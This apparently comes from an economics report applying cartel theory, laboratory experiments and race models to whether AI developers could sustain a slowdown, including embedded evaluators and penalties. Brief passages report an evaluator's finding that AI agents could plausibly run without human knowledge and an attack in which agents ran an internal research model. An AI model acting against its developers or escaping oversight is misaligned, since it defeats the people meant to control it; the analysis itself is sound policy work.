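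## What laboratory and historical cartels show about the number of firms

Adding firms raises the critical discount factor because each firm has a smaller share of the profit to lose. It also makes an agreement harder to negotiate and adds members that might break it.

Suppose each developer's preferred length for a joint slowdown is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months. On average, the longest and shortest preferences will differ by four months with two developers, eight months with five and almost ten months with ten. If any developer can veto a slowdown longer than it wants, the agreed length will average four months with two developers, two months with five and about one month with ten.

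Some groups of firms differ too much to agree. Levenstein and Suslow's survey of research on real cartels, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), cites the American pasta industry of the 1930s. Large, low-cost producers wanted a very different price from small, high-cost ones, and the two groups failed to collude even while federal law allowed them to.

If each of *n* firms has an independent probability *p* of defecting in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%:

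| Firms | At least one defects within a year | Nobody defects for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 23% | 28% |
| 10 | 40% | 8% |

Defections are unlikely to be fully independent, since a research breakthrough or an investment boom would tempt every developer in the same year. If all developers always responded alike, the chance of any defection would be 5% regardless of how many there were. Events within a single company, such as a cash shortage or a new chief executive, are closer to independent. One defection also needn't end an agreement if the other members can punish it and carry on.

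### Why four are few and six are many

Large groups can struggle even when nobody is able to cheat. In Selten (1973), *A simple model of imperfect competition*, firms first decide whether to join cartel negotiations, without knowing what the others will do. Those that join then propose limits on their sales, and a set of limits becomes binding if every firm it covers has proposed exactly that set. Finally, all the firms choose how much to sell, and cartel members can't exceed their limits.

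A cartel can be hard to form because a firm may do better by letting the others form it. The table shows these rules applied to the same market as the earlier output cartel.

| Firms | Profit of each if all join | Profit of one that stays out | Profit of each other firm if one stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| 5 | 720 | 900 | 450 |
| 6 | 600 | 900 | 360 |

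A single firm outside the cartel always earns 900, because the cartel sells 60 units in total whatever its size and the outsider adds 30 more. A firm's share of the profit from a complete cartel shrinks as the number of firms grows. With three firms, a firm earns less by staying out than by joining, and with four it earns the same either way. With five, each firm would rather be the one outside. The other four could still form a cartel without it, since each would earn 450 instead of the 400 it would earn if all five competed, but the firms would first have to agree on which one stayed out.

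Selten concluded that five is the dividing line between few and many firms. There are four to six frontier AI developers, so their number could fall on either side of it. The exact line depends on his assumptions that the firms are identical and that the price falls steadily as sales rise. He also assumed away cheating, which AI developers would have to worry about.

### Markets in the laboratory

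Economists can vary the number of firms by having volunteers play the sellers and paying them according to their profits. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) compared markets with two, three, four and five sellers, who repeatedly chose how much to sell. Pairs sometimes colluded to restrict their sales. Groups of three tended to sell about as much as theory predicts for competing firms, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups sold more than predicted.

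More practice doesn't seem to help groups of four collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs gradually became collusive, as in an earlier experiment, but no group of four did so permanently. Average sales in the groups of four stayed above the competitive prediction. In the market in the table, four firms would sell a total of 60 units if they colluded perfectly and 96 if they competed, so a similar result would mean sales above 96.

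The results for two and three sellers are less clear. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that in 1963 Fouraker and Siegel found only slightly more collusion in pairs than in groups of three. In 2014, Waichman and colleagues found that a larger share of pairs than of groups of three were collusive when the players couldn't communicate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among the managers they tested. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the laboratory results to chief executives.

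The number of sellers also matters when they can't retaliate. In another experiment, twelve people named prices in each of ten rounds, and the experimenters then matched them at random into markets of two, three or four. The seller with the lowest price won the market. In markets of two, the winning price stayed well above the competitive level, but in markets of three or four it fell close to that level as the players gained experience. Nobody could target a rival for punishment in the next round, because the markets kept changing. A simpler explanation than retaliation is that a seller with more rivals is more likely to meet one that sets a low price.

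Communication makes collusion easier. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, compared price-setting markets with and without communication between sellers. Talking raised profits whatever the number of firms, but it raised them most in medium-sized industries, probably because pairs can often collude without talking and large groups have trouble even when they talk. Sellers that had talked also kept colluding after the experimenters cut off communication.

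If AI developers resemble the laboratory sellers, four to six of them would be unlikely to slow down by copying one another without communicating, but could gain a lot from discussing terms. However, the sellers only had to agree on a price that everyone could see, while developers would have to agree on what counts as slowing down, and each would have billions of dollars at stake.

### How long real cartels lasted

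Real cartels often last longer than the laboratory results might suggest. In the collections of cartels that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, the average duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years, and is about five years overall. An average cartel would outlast the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. But many cartels collapse in their first year, while a good number last five to ten years and a few last for decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, ended after ten months in 1990 because a major producer wouldn't cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

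Some of these figures overstate how long cartels were effective. Researchers often use the dates of the formal agreement, but members may stop obeying an agreement long before they dissolve it. The study behind the 3.7-year average dated each cartel's end by a specific event that broke it up or forced its members to reorganise.

In the 19 industries for which Levenstein and Suslow examined detailed case studies, disputes over terms ended about a quarter of cartel agreements and secret cheating ended fewer than a tenth. New competitors ended just over a third, and war or legal action ended about a quarter. Statistical studies of international cartels attribute collapse to members' conduct more often, in between 24% and 59% of cases, but those figures combine cheating with disagreements over matters such as market shares.

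The formulas for patience therefore cover only one reason cartels fail, cheating, and perhaps not the most common one. Cheating may be rare in the case studies because lasting cartels learn to prevent it, or because industries where it would be common never form a cartel that anyone can study. Even so, a pacing agreement written for today's AI models would need new terms after each breakthrough, and each renegotiation would reopen the question of which developers have to give up what.

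### Why the number of firms predicts so little

The case studies show no simple link between how many members a cartel had and how long it lasted.

| Cartel | Members | Average length of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rayon | 2 | 8 years |
| Railways, US Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 years |
| Cement, South Africa | 4 | 40 years |
| Railways, US South | 15 | 5 years |
| Beer, Sweden | 23–193 | 29 years |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 years |

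Statistical studies also conflict. Two American studies found that cartels with more members lasted longer. In one, by the legal scholar Richard Posner, 52% of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. This is weak evidence that larger cartels last longer, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time in samples this small. But it doesn't support the opposite view, that small cartels last longer. Members' combined market share is a more consistent guide, and three studies found that cartels lasted longer when it was higher.

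One likely reason the link is weak is that large groups get help. Industry associations took part in all the cartels with many members, both in the case studies and among the international cartels that American and European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s. Every prosecuted cartel with more than about six firms relied on an association or a government to organise it. The Swedish brewers first negotiated for about ten years with little success. Their 1894 cartel had better means of control than the earlier attempts, and in 1906, with a stronger association behind them, they formed one that lasted 50 years.

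The industry-funded standards body that Hassabis proposed could do similar work for AI developers. It could call meetings, update the terms and settle disputes, so that companies wouldn't have to handle everything through separate talks between each pair, of which there are ten among five companies and 15 among six.

Collusion can also affect the number of firms. High cartel prices let inefficient firms survive, so a cartel may have many members because it has lasted a long time. Firms in an industry with very few competitors may not need a formal cartel. Levenstein and Suslow describe a study of 151 British industries, 71 of which had legally registered cartels. Cartels became more common as the largest firms' share of the market rose, but only up to a point.

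### The cartels that researchers never see

Researchers who study illegal cartels mostly know about the ones that prosecutors caught, and those may not be typical. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of exposing the cartel. Over three years, a cartel with two members then has an 11% chance of exposure, and one with ten members has a 45% chance. If both sizes were equally common, court records would contain about four times as many ten-member cartels as two-member ones.

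This might explain why prosecuted cartels often have many members, but it doesn't explain why the larger ones in Posner's data lasted longer. If anything, authorities should catch larger cartels sooner, because they have more potential informants. The small groups missing from the data may matter more. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared laboratory markets of two, four and six firms, with and without written messages. Without messages, two firms colluded more easily than larger groups did. Such pairs have less reason to set up a cartel, since they already earn extra profit without one. If the pairs that trust each other most never form a cartel, the two-firm cartels in court records will be the ones that found cooperation difficult.

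Failed cartels are also hard to find, because one that collapses in its first month may leave no documents and scholars tend to write about industries with long or eventful histories. As a result, cartels look more durable than they are.

Legal cartels avoid part of the problem, because their members had no reason to hide. They are also a better comparison for a restraint agreement that developers announced publicly. Before the Second World War, members of many international cartels could meet openly and fine each other, but they couldn't ask a court to enforce their agreements. A sample of legal Japanese export cartels had the longest average life, 10 years, and industry concentration made no significant difference to how long they lasted. But the Japanese state actively supported those cartels, so their record is better evidence of what a government-backed agreement could achieve than of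 what developers could do alone.

### More developers in models of the AI race

In AI races, the number of developers may also affect how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

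If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If μ rises to 2, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, the chance is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more danger. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed and less into safety. The paper assumes that this total is fixed, but a real entrant may bring new investors and chips into the industry.

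In their model, a firm expects to gain from being the one that achieves AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and every firm loses 500 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 90 − 50 = 40. If extra competitors raise the risk to 20%, winning is worth 80 − 100 = −20. A firm would still rather win than let a rival win at the same risk, because its expected loss would then be 100. But every firm would prefer that nobody finished, leaving them all at zero. In this example, a crowded race gives the firms a stronger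 shared reason to stop, but their number also makes an agreement harder to reach.

Extra resources always make firms move faster, but when the number of firms is below the same cutoff, they may also spend enough on safety to reduce the risk. Above the cutoff, extra resources make the race more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cap on computing power could increase the risk if only two or three developers were racing.

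### Races between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* also ran its simulated race with three, four and five companies. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily as companies were added. The pattern depended on the model playing and on the persona in its instructions, such as an executive who believes rivals do better through mutual restraint.

Even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 4/*N* − 1 per round before the final prize, where *N* is the number of companies. That is 0.33 with three companies, zero with four and a loss of 0.2 with five. A model might therefore behave differently in a larger race because playing safe earns less, rather than because it has more rivals to trust.

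The experiment is even weaker evidence of how a company's board would behave. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to label their answers, could change their later choices even though the rules stayed the same. A board can have staff check the numbers, and its members have to answer to investors, regulators and courts for the decision. The researchers limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

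## Detecting a firm that breaks the agreement

Other members can't punish a violation they don't know about, so a firm that breaks the agreement has a reason to hide it. A cartel member can give secret discounts, and an AI developer can train a model without announcing it. The other members then have to judge whether a firm has broken the agreement from indirect signs, which also change for innocent reasons.

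### Inferring a secret price cut from lost customers

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that cartels are hard to police mainly because their members lack information. A secret price cut helps a seller only if it attracts customers, so rivals can look for customers who leave them. But some customers would have left anyway. Suppose a firm has 100 regular customers, each with a 90% chance of returning. It expects to lose 10, with a standard deviation (the typical variation due to chance) of 3. Losing 13 would be weak evidence of cheating, but losing 20 would be hard to explain by chance. With 400 customers, the standard deviation is 6, or 1.5% of the total instead of 3%, so a rival can take a smaller share before the firm becomes suspicious.

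Cheating is also easier to detect over many observations. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 might be bad luck, but losing at the same rate over 1,000 rounds, or 400 times, almost certainly isn't. Frontier developers release only a few major models a year, so their rivals would have far fewer observations to judge them on.

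Firms can also detect cheating by sharing information. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers have 100 customers between them. One seller could raise its sales by about 50% by taking a few customers from each rival without making any of them suspicious. If the other nine pool their information, that figure falls to about 29%. However, one of the firms sharing information may itself be cheating.

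New customers make cheating easier to hide, because nobody can tell which seller they would have chosen if every firm had kept to the agreement. With five sellers and 100 existing customers, a firm that cheats can gain 4% in sales undetected if new customers arrive at a rate of 1% per period, and 16% if they arrive at a rate of 25%. AI companies' sales have been multiplying within a year, so a jump in one developer's sales would be poor evidence that it had broken an agreement.

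Stigler's data gave his theory only modest support. Among American steel products in 1939, those with the most varied prices had the largest average discounts. He took this as a sign that poor information encourages price-cutting, but secret discounts would themselves make prices more varied.

### Punishing firms that didn't cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that polices itself even though each firm sees only the market price, not how much its rivals sell. A low price may mean that a firm sold too much, or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore compete for a while whenever the price falls below a set level, and then return to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The price wars are still necessary, because a firm could profit by cheating if low prices had no consequence.

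The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much developers can lose this way. Each developer earns 10 per period if both pace, 14 if it alone races, and 6 if both race. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the developers can't see each other's effort, only an alarm such as a surprisingly strong new model. The alarm occurs in 10% of periods when both pace and 60% when one secretly races. To deter defection, they have to answer every alarm with five periods of racing. Two honest developers would then pace for ten periods at a time, on average, and spend a third of their time racing.

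If better monitoring cut false alarms to 2% and caught 90% of defections, two periods of racing would be enough to deter defection, and honest developers would race only about 4% of the time. But if false alarms stayed at 10% and a defection raised the chance of an alarm only to 40%, even the threat of permanent racing wouldn't deter defection. False alarms also do more harm here than in an ordinary cartel, because an unnecessary price war benefits customers, while an unnecessary AI race could cause a disaster.

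Clarke (1983) noted that in Stigler's theory, what looks like cheating may be just an unusual result. For AI developers, that result would be a breakthrough. Suppose developer B thinks there is a 10% chance that developer A is secretly breaking the agreement. A then releases a much better model, which had a 60% chance of happening if A was breaking the agreement and a 15% chance if A was keeping it. B should raise its estimate to 31%, which means A is still probably keeping the agreement. An inspector who catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 2% of compliant firms could largely settle the question, because a clean report would lower B's estimate to 4% and a report of a violation would raise it to 95%.

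### What outsiders can see of a developer

Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied cartels in which everyone can see the members' sales but not their prices, as in Stigler's theory. AI developers are in a similar position, because anyone can test a released model but outsiders can't see the work behind it. Detecting a breach therefore requires combining several partial signs.

| Sign | What it can show | What it leaves out |
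|---|---|---|
| Released models | Abilities that customers can use | Stronger models kept for internal use |
| Chip purchases | How much computing power the developer owns | Rented chips, and what any of the chips are doing |
| Power use | Roughly how much computing is going on | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Staff | Hiring, departures and areas of interest | Research done by AI systems |

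A developer could move a tenth of its chips from serving customers to training a secret model without buying anything or using noticeably more power. Algorithmic gains are even harder to see. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability, the developer can get twice as much out of the same data centre.

Internal models can also matter far more than outsiders realise. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were running an internal OpenAI research model.

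A firm's employees may be the best source of information about violations. Stigler calculated that if a firm gives secret discounts to *n* customers, and a rival has a probability *p* of hearing about each one, the rival will hear about at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula works for employees who know about a secret training run. If each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is 95% with 300 employees but only 10% with ten. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer employees will need to know what the company is doing, so leaks will become less likely.

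### Which promises are easiest to check

Stigler thought firms could collude on things other than price if they could agree on a clear policy and detect breaches of it. He gave "directions of research" as an example of a choice with no clear best policy.

Delayed releases meet both conditions. So do limits on new data centres, which are large and slow to build, but these limits don't affect the computing power that developers already have. A cap on the size of a training run is easy to state, but checking it requires the company's computing records, and the company might split one run into several or call it something else. An inspector can easily confirm that a company ran the tests required by a shared safety standard, but it is harder to judge whether the company ran them well.

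Limits on using AI to improve AI are probably the hardest to verify, because a programmer can use the same tools to fix a billing system or to help build the next model. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is easier to check than a general limit because it sets a date. Someone with access to the company's usage records could see whether anyone had used the model for that purpose before then.

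The easiest promises to verify do the least to slow self-improvement. Stigler observed that a cartel with weak enforcement must keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members have little to gain by cheating. Developers could similarly accept a milder limit on research until they can better verify a strict one.

### How long a developer can race in secret

Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing also covers firms that can't see each other's internal AI models. Each AI model stays hidden for a fixed lag, *L*, before the firm deploys it, and only deployed models affect profits and danger. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore has a time *L* to build a lasting lead before its rival can respond.

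Take the earlier values of α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives secret racing a value of

0.417 − 0.072 exp(−2.4*L*).

Pacing is worth 0.400. With no lag, racing is worth only 0.345, but its value rises with *L* and reaches 0.400 when *L* is about 0.61. Pacing is an equilibrium only up to that point. The longest workable lag depends heavily on the danger:

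| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any length |

A firm has no reason to race if the hazard is 1.0 or higher, even if nobody would ever find out. Even immediate detection wouldn't sustain pacing if the hazard is below 0.5.

These figures are calculated from the paper's formula, and the lags are in model time, not years. If joint racing doubled the firms' profits every year, one unit of model time would be about 17 months, and a lag of 0.61 would be about 10.5 months. But the same conversion would mean that the firms value a dollar of next year's profit at only 12.5 cents. The formula shows that a longer lag makes secret racing more attractive, but it doesn't establish how many months real developers have to detect cheating.

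The model also treats AI systems as harmless until they are deployed, but the July attack showed that undeployed systems can do harm. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through evaluators who work inside the company. This would shorten or remove the lag.

### When firms can't tell whether a rival has stopped

A developer that stops also needs its rivals to know that it has. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until the rival learns, it keeps developing, so the firm that stopped loses business and still faces the risk of disaster. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, neither wants to stop first, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium.

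For exponential profits and a constant hazard λ that is greater than α, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α).

With the paper's example values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1), the limit on the delay is 15 units of time. If *r* is 1, meaning the firms care much less about the future, the limit drops to 1.5. If the delay is below the limit, at least one of these firms always stops eventually, but each would rather stop second. While a firm waits for proof that its rival has stopped, it keeps improving its own technology. When news of a stop travels quickly, the expected extra progress from waiting is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

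The firms may also doubt whether their rival would ever stop. They can then end the race either by stopping together on an agreed date or by one firm stopping first and hoping the other follows. The table shows the probability each firm must assign to its rival being willing to stop, using the same example values with *r* at 0.1. The last column is for two willing firms that each put this probability at 8.3%.

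| Average delay | Chance needed to stop together | Chance needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | They may stop together or race forever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% | They race forever |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | They race forever |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% | One can stop first and the other follow |

Faster detection does harm at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When the average delay is 4, a firm that doesn't stop on the agreed date will probably have to race for a long time before it learns that its rival did. At 2, it can find out sooner, so both firms prefer to wait. But faster detection also shortens the time for which a firm that stops first is exposed, and by the time the delay is down to 0.5, stopping first is worth the risk.

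At 8.3%, the two firms are barely above the threshold for stopping first, and in some equilibria they could still race forever. If the odds that a rival is willing were three times the threshold odds, the chance that two willing firms never stopped would be at most one in nine.

A modest improvement in monitoring could undermine a pause that depends on all AI developers stopping on the same day. The risk is greatest when the developers barely trust each other, and it would be smaller if they could reverse the pause.

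### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had tried a more limited version of outside evaluation before Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The evaluators used each company's most capable internal models and saw private information, including how the company used its models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

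This is much more than a rival could learn from chip purchases or power use. But METR was studying whether AI agents might act against their developers, not whether any company had broken a speed limit. It concluded that agents plausibly could start running on a small scale without human knowledge. The pilot ended on 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May, so the pilot could not have detected a secret training run that began on 17 March.

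Permanent access can close that gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove some details, such as customer data and parts of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

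OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement breaks Altman's promise because it gives them less access than employees have. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thought this might be a retreat from Altman's stronger pledge. So by December 2026, the two companies had given evaluators access on different terms, and a rival would have more reason to trust a clean report on Anthropic than one on OpenAI.

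Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisors, an AI company that volunteers access could presumably withdraw it. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it depends on companies for access and free use of models. An evaluator that reported a breach could lose both unless the agreement or a law guaranteed them.

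### Shared data could also support a price cartel

The information that exposes a secret training run could also expose a secret discount. Developers publish list prices but can negotiate lower ones with large customers, which is where Stigler expected cheating. If rivals could see how much computing power each developer devoted to its customers, they could spot the extra business from a discount. In the earlier example with five firms competing on price, collusion held only if rivals responded to cheating within 5.4 months. Monthly reports on computing use could let them respond well within that time.

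Stigler thought collusion would work best against buyers who correctly report every seller's offer. His example was governments, which open sealed bids in public and so reveal any supplier that undercuts the others. More openness among sellers can therefore hurt their customers. Knowledge of each other's unreleased models would have a similar effect, since a developer that knew its rivals had nothing better on the way could safely raise its price.

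An evaluator could reduce this risk by telling rivals only whether a developer had kept within its limits. Anthropic already treats computing and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and says it wants evaluators to share evidence and conclusions about risk instead. A yes-or-no report would contain little that helps firms set prices, and it could reach rivals as quickly as the full data. But rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgment in doubtful cases, such as whether two medium-sized training runs were parts of one large run.

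Using an outside evaluator doesn't by itself prevent collusion. The risk depends on which facts the evaluator passes on. Firms in one price-fixing case hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports, so that each could be sure the others were keeping to the deal.

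## Punishments that rivals could carry out

Catching a firm that breaks an agreement deters cheating only if the other members then punish it, and most punishments also hurt the members that carry them out. A threat is credible if the firms that made it would still choose to carry it out after a member cheats. A set of strategies is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it passes this test in every situation that could arise, including those nobody expects. The grim trigger passes in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but its punishment never ends and is no harsher in any one year than ordinary competition.

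### Short, severe punishments

Dilip Abreu worked out a stronger threat in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986). He showed that in the best punishment that treats all firms alike, the firms first compete much harder than usual (the "stick"), then go back to cooperating (the "carrot").

In the earlier output cartel, two firms sell 30 units each and earn 1,800, but either could earn 2,025 for one period by selling 45. Under a grim trigger, they need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain the cartel. Suppose they instead respond to any breach by selling 50 units each for one period, then return to 30. During the punishment, the price falls from 70 to 30 and each firm earns 1,000. A defector gains 225 from the breach but loses 800 in the next period, so a discount factor of 225/800, or about 0.28, is enough to deter a breach.

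The firms must also be willing to go through with the punishment. While its rival sells 50 units, a firm would earn the most that period by selling only 35, which would bring in 1,225 instead of 1,000. But the other firm would treat this as a new breach, and the punishment would start again. The firm that sold 35 would gain 225 now and lose 800 next period, so it also carries out the punishment at any discount factor above 0.28. Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) builds a general framework on this idea. Each player has a punishment, which begins if that player departs from the original plan or from a punishment already under way.

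Harsh punishments also help larger groups sustain collusion. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, gives a formula under which such a punishment lowers the critical discount factor for five firms in this market from 0.64 to 0.44. In the punishment period, each firm sells so much that the price drops to zero, and each loses 576. The chapter also considers price wars that last several periods and restart if any firm refuses to fight. The best of these wars require no more patience from firms than the one-period punishment.

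AI developers can't punish a defector more harshly by racing harder, because racing already means going at full speed. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer can always earn 6 by racing, whatever its rival does. Rivals could impose a harsher punishment by selling AI services below cost. If a year-long price war left each developer with a payoff of −2, a defector would gain 4 from racing and then lose 12 compared with continued restraint, so the critical discount factor would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. A price war would also punish the defector without anyone training a more dangerous model. But a developer that was short of cash might not survive it, and low prices would lead customers to use existing models more.

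### The temptation to forgive

Abreu's plan stops any one firm from backing out of the punishment, but the firms could all back out together. In the output cartel, both earn 1,000 if they carry out the punishment and 1,800 if they skip it. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that firms that can talk to each other would skip it. The victim might even propose overlooking the breach and continuing to cooperate, and a firm that expects this has no reason to keep to the agreement.

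Farrell and Maskin therefore look for agreements in which the firms never reach a point where they would all rather switch to another part of the same plan. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can achieve this by making the offender compensate its victim. Suppose A races while B paces. For the next year A must pace while B races, so A earns 3 and B earns 14, and then both pace again. B won't agree to skip the punishment, because it would then earn 10 that year instead of 14.

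A also has a reason to accept the penance. If it refused and raced, it would earn 6 this year instead of 3, but it would have to start the penance again next year and lose 7. In the original breach, A gains 4 and loses 7 a year later, so this arrangement needs a discount factor of at least 4/7, or 0.57, slightly more than the 0.50 a grim trigger needs. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that a prisoner's dilemma needn't require any extra patience, and a more finely adjusted penance would remove the difference here.

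In other markets, the temptation to forgive rules out some agreements. Farrell and Maskin studied two firms that choose how much to sell and have no production costs. An agreement between them can last only if each receives at least a ninth of the cartel's profit, however patient they are. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third. To punish a firm with a smaller share, its rival would have to compete so hard that the rival itself earned less than under the agreement, so the rival would rather forgive. A slowdown that gave one of two developers nearly all the profit might therefore collapse even if the other had agreed to the terms.

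These results apply to two firms. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their approach suited larger groups, because some members could make a separate deal. If one of five developers defected, it might need to win back only one or two of the others, such as the owner of a data centre it wanted to rent.

The argument also assumes that an old agreement loses all force once the firms renegotiate it. Other theorists have modeled agreements in which any firm can insist on returning to the original terms, which makes many more punishments believable. Developers could write a similar contract that requires every member's consent to waive a penalty, or that lets an outside body impose it.

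### When the punishment is another race

Resuming a dangerous race is a poor punishment because it also harms the innocent firm, whose incentive to forgive grows with the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, two firms that are level with safety lose nothing by resuming the race if the effective hazard is 0.5. With the numbers used earlier, they lose 14% of the value of their future profits if it is 0.9, and 22% if it is 1.2.

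Above a hazard of 1.0, a firm at the frontier might not carry out the threat even if nobody offered it a deal. If it stays level with safety for two units of time instead of racing, it ends up one unit of capability lower, which divides its later profit by about 7.4. But it also avoids two units of danger. At a constant hazard of 0.9, this multiplies its chance of surviving to any later date by about 6, too little to make up for the lost profit. At 1.2 the multiple is about 11, so the firm does better to hold back.

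If every firm recognises that the hazard is this high, the agreement doesn't need the threat of punishment, because the same calculation removes the reason to defect. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms facing such a hazard can advance at the speed of safety whatever their rivals have done.

The difficult range is an effective hazard just below 1.0. A firm can still gain by racing in secret, so the others need a punishment, but they would lose about a seventh of what they have if they carried out a threat to race. They might do better to demand that the defector wait while they catch up. The frontier would then move no further ahead of safety, and the innocent firms would gain from enforcing the penalty. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead waits voluntarily, but only because its rival will pace after catching up. If the rival were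 going to keep racing, waiting would be worth 0.340 per unit of current profit and racing 0.345.

### Penalties aimed at the defector

Developers could avoid punishing themselves by choosing a penalty that falls mainly on the firm that broke the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains $4 billion in one year. Suppose it then returns to the agreement and, if the others catch it, pays a penalty a year later. At a discount factor of 0.8 and a 90% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 4/(0.8 × 0.9), or $5.6 billion, to deter defection. If the chance of detection is only 40%, the minimum penalty rises to $12.5 billion, which is more than a developer earns in a year of pacing.

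The law limits who can impose such penalties. In the United States, a company acting alone can usually choose whom to deal with, but competitors that agree not to deal with another firm risk breaking antitrust law.

| Penalty | Who could impose it | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the punisher | If developers act jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from shared research | The other members | Weeks or months | The defector's own contributions | Safer with a published rule, riskier if rivals can't compete without the research |
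| Withheld chips | Chip makers | Months | Lost sales, unless others want the chips | High risk of an illegal boycott |
| Withheld cloud capacity | Cloud companies | Days or weeks, if contracts allow it | Lost revenue and possible lawsuits | High risk of an illegal boycott |
| Lost contracts | Customers and governments | Months, often at renewal | The trouble of switching | Customers can decide separately, but developers risk a boycott if they organise it |
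| Public exposure | Evaluators, employees or rivals | Days | Little, if the claim is true | Usually lawful if accurate and not part of a plan to cut the firm off |
| Contractual damages | A court or arbitrator | Years, or weeks with a deposit | Legal fees | Enforceable only if the agreement itself is lawful |

Exclusion from shared research would hurt a defector more if it was struggling to keep up than if it had defected to take the lead. Withholding safety findings would make the defector's models more dangerous to all the members, but they could instead withhold cost-cutting research and keep sharing safety results with the defector.

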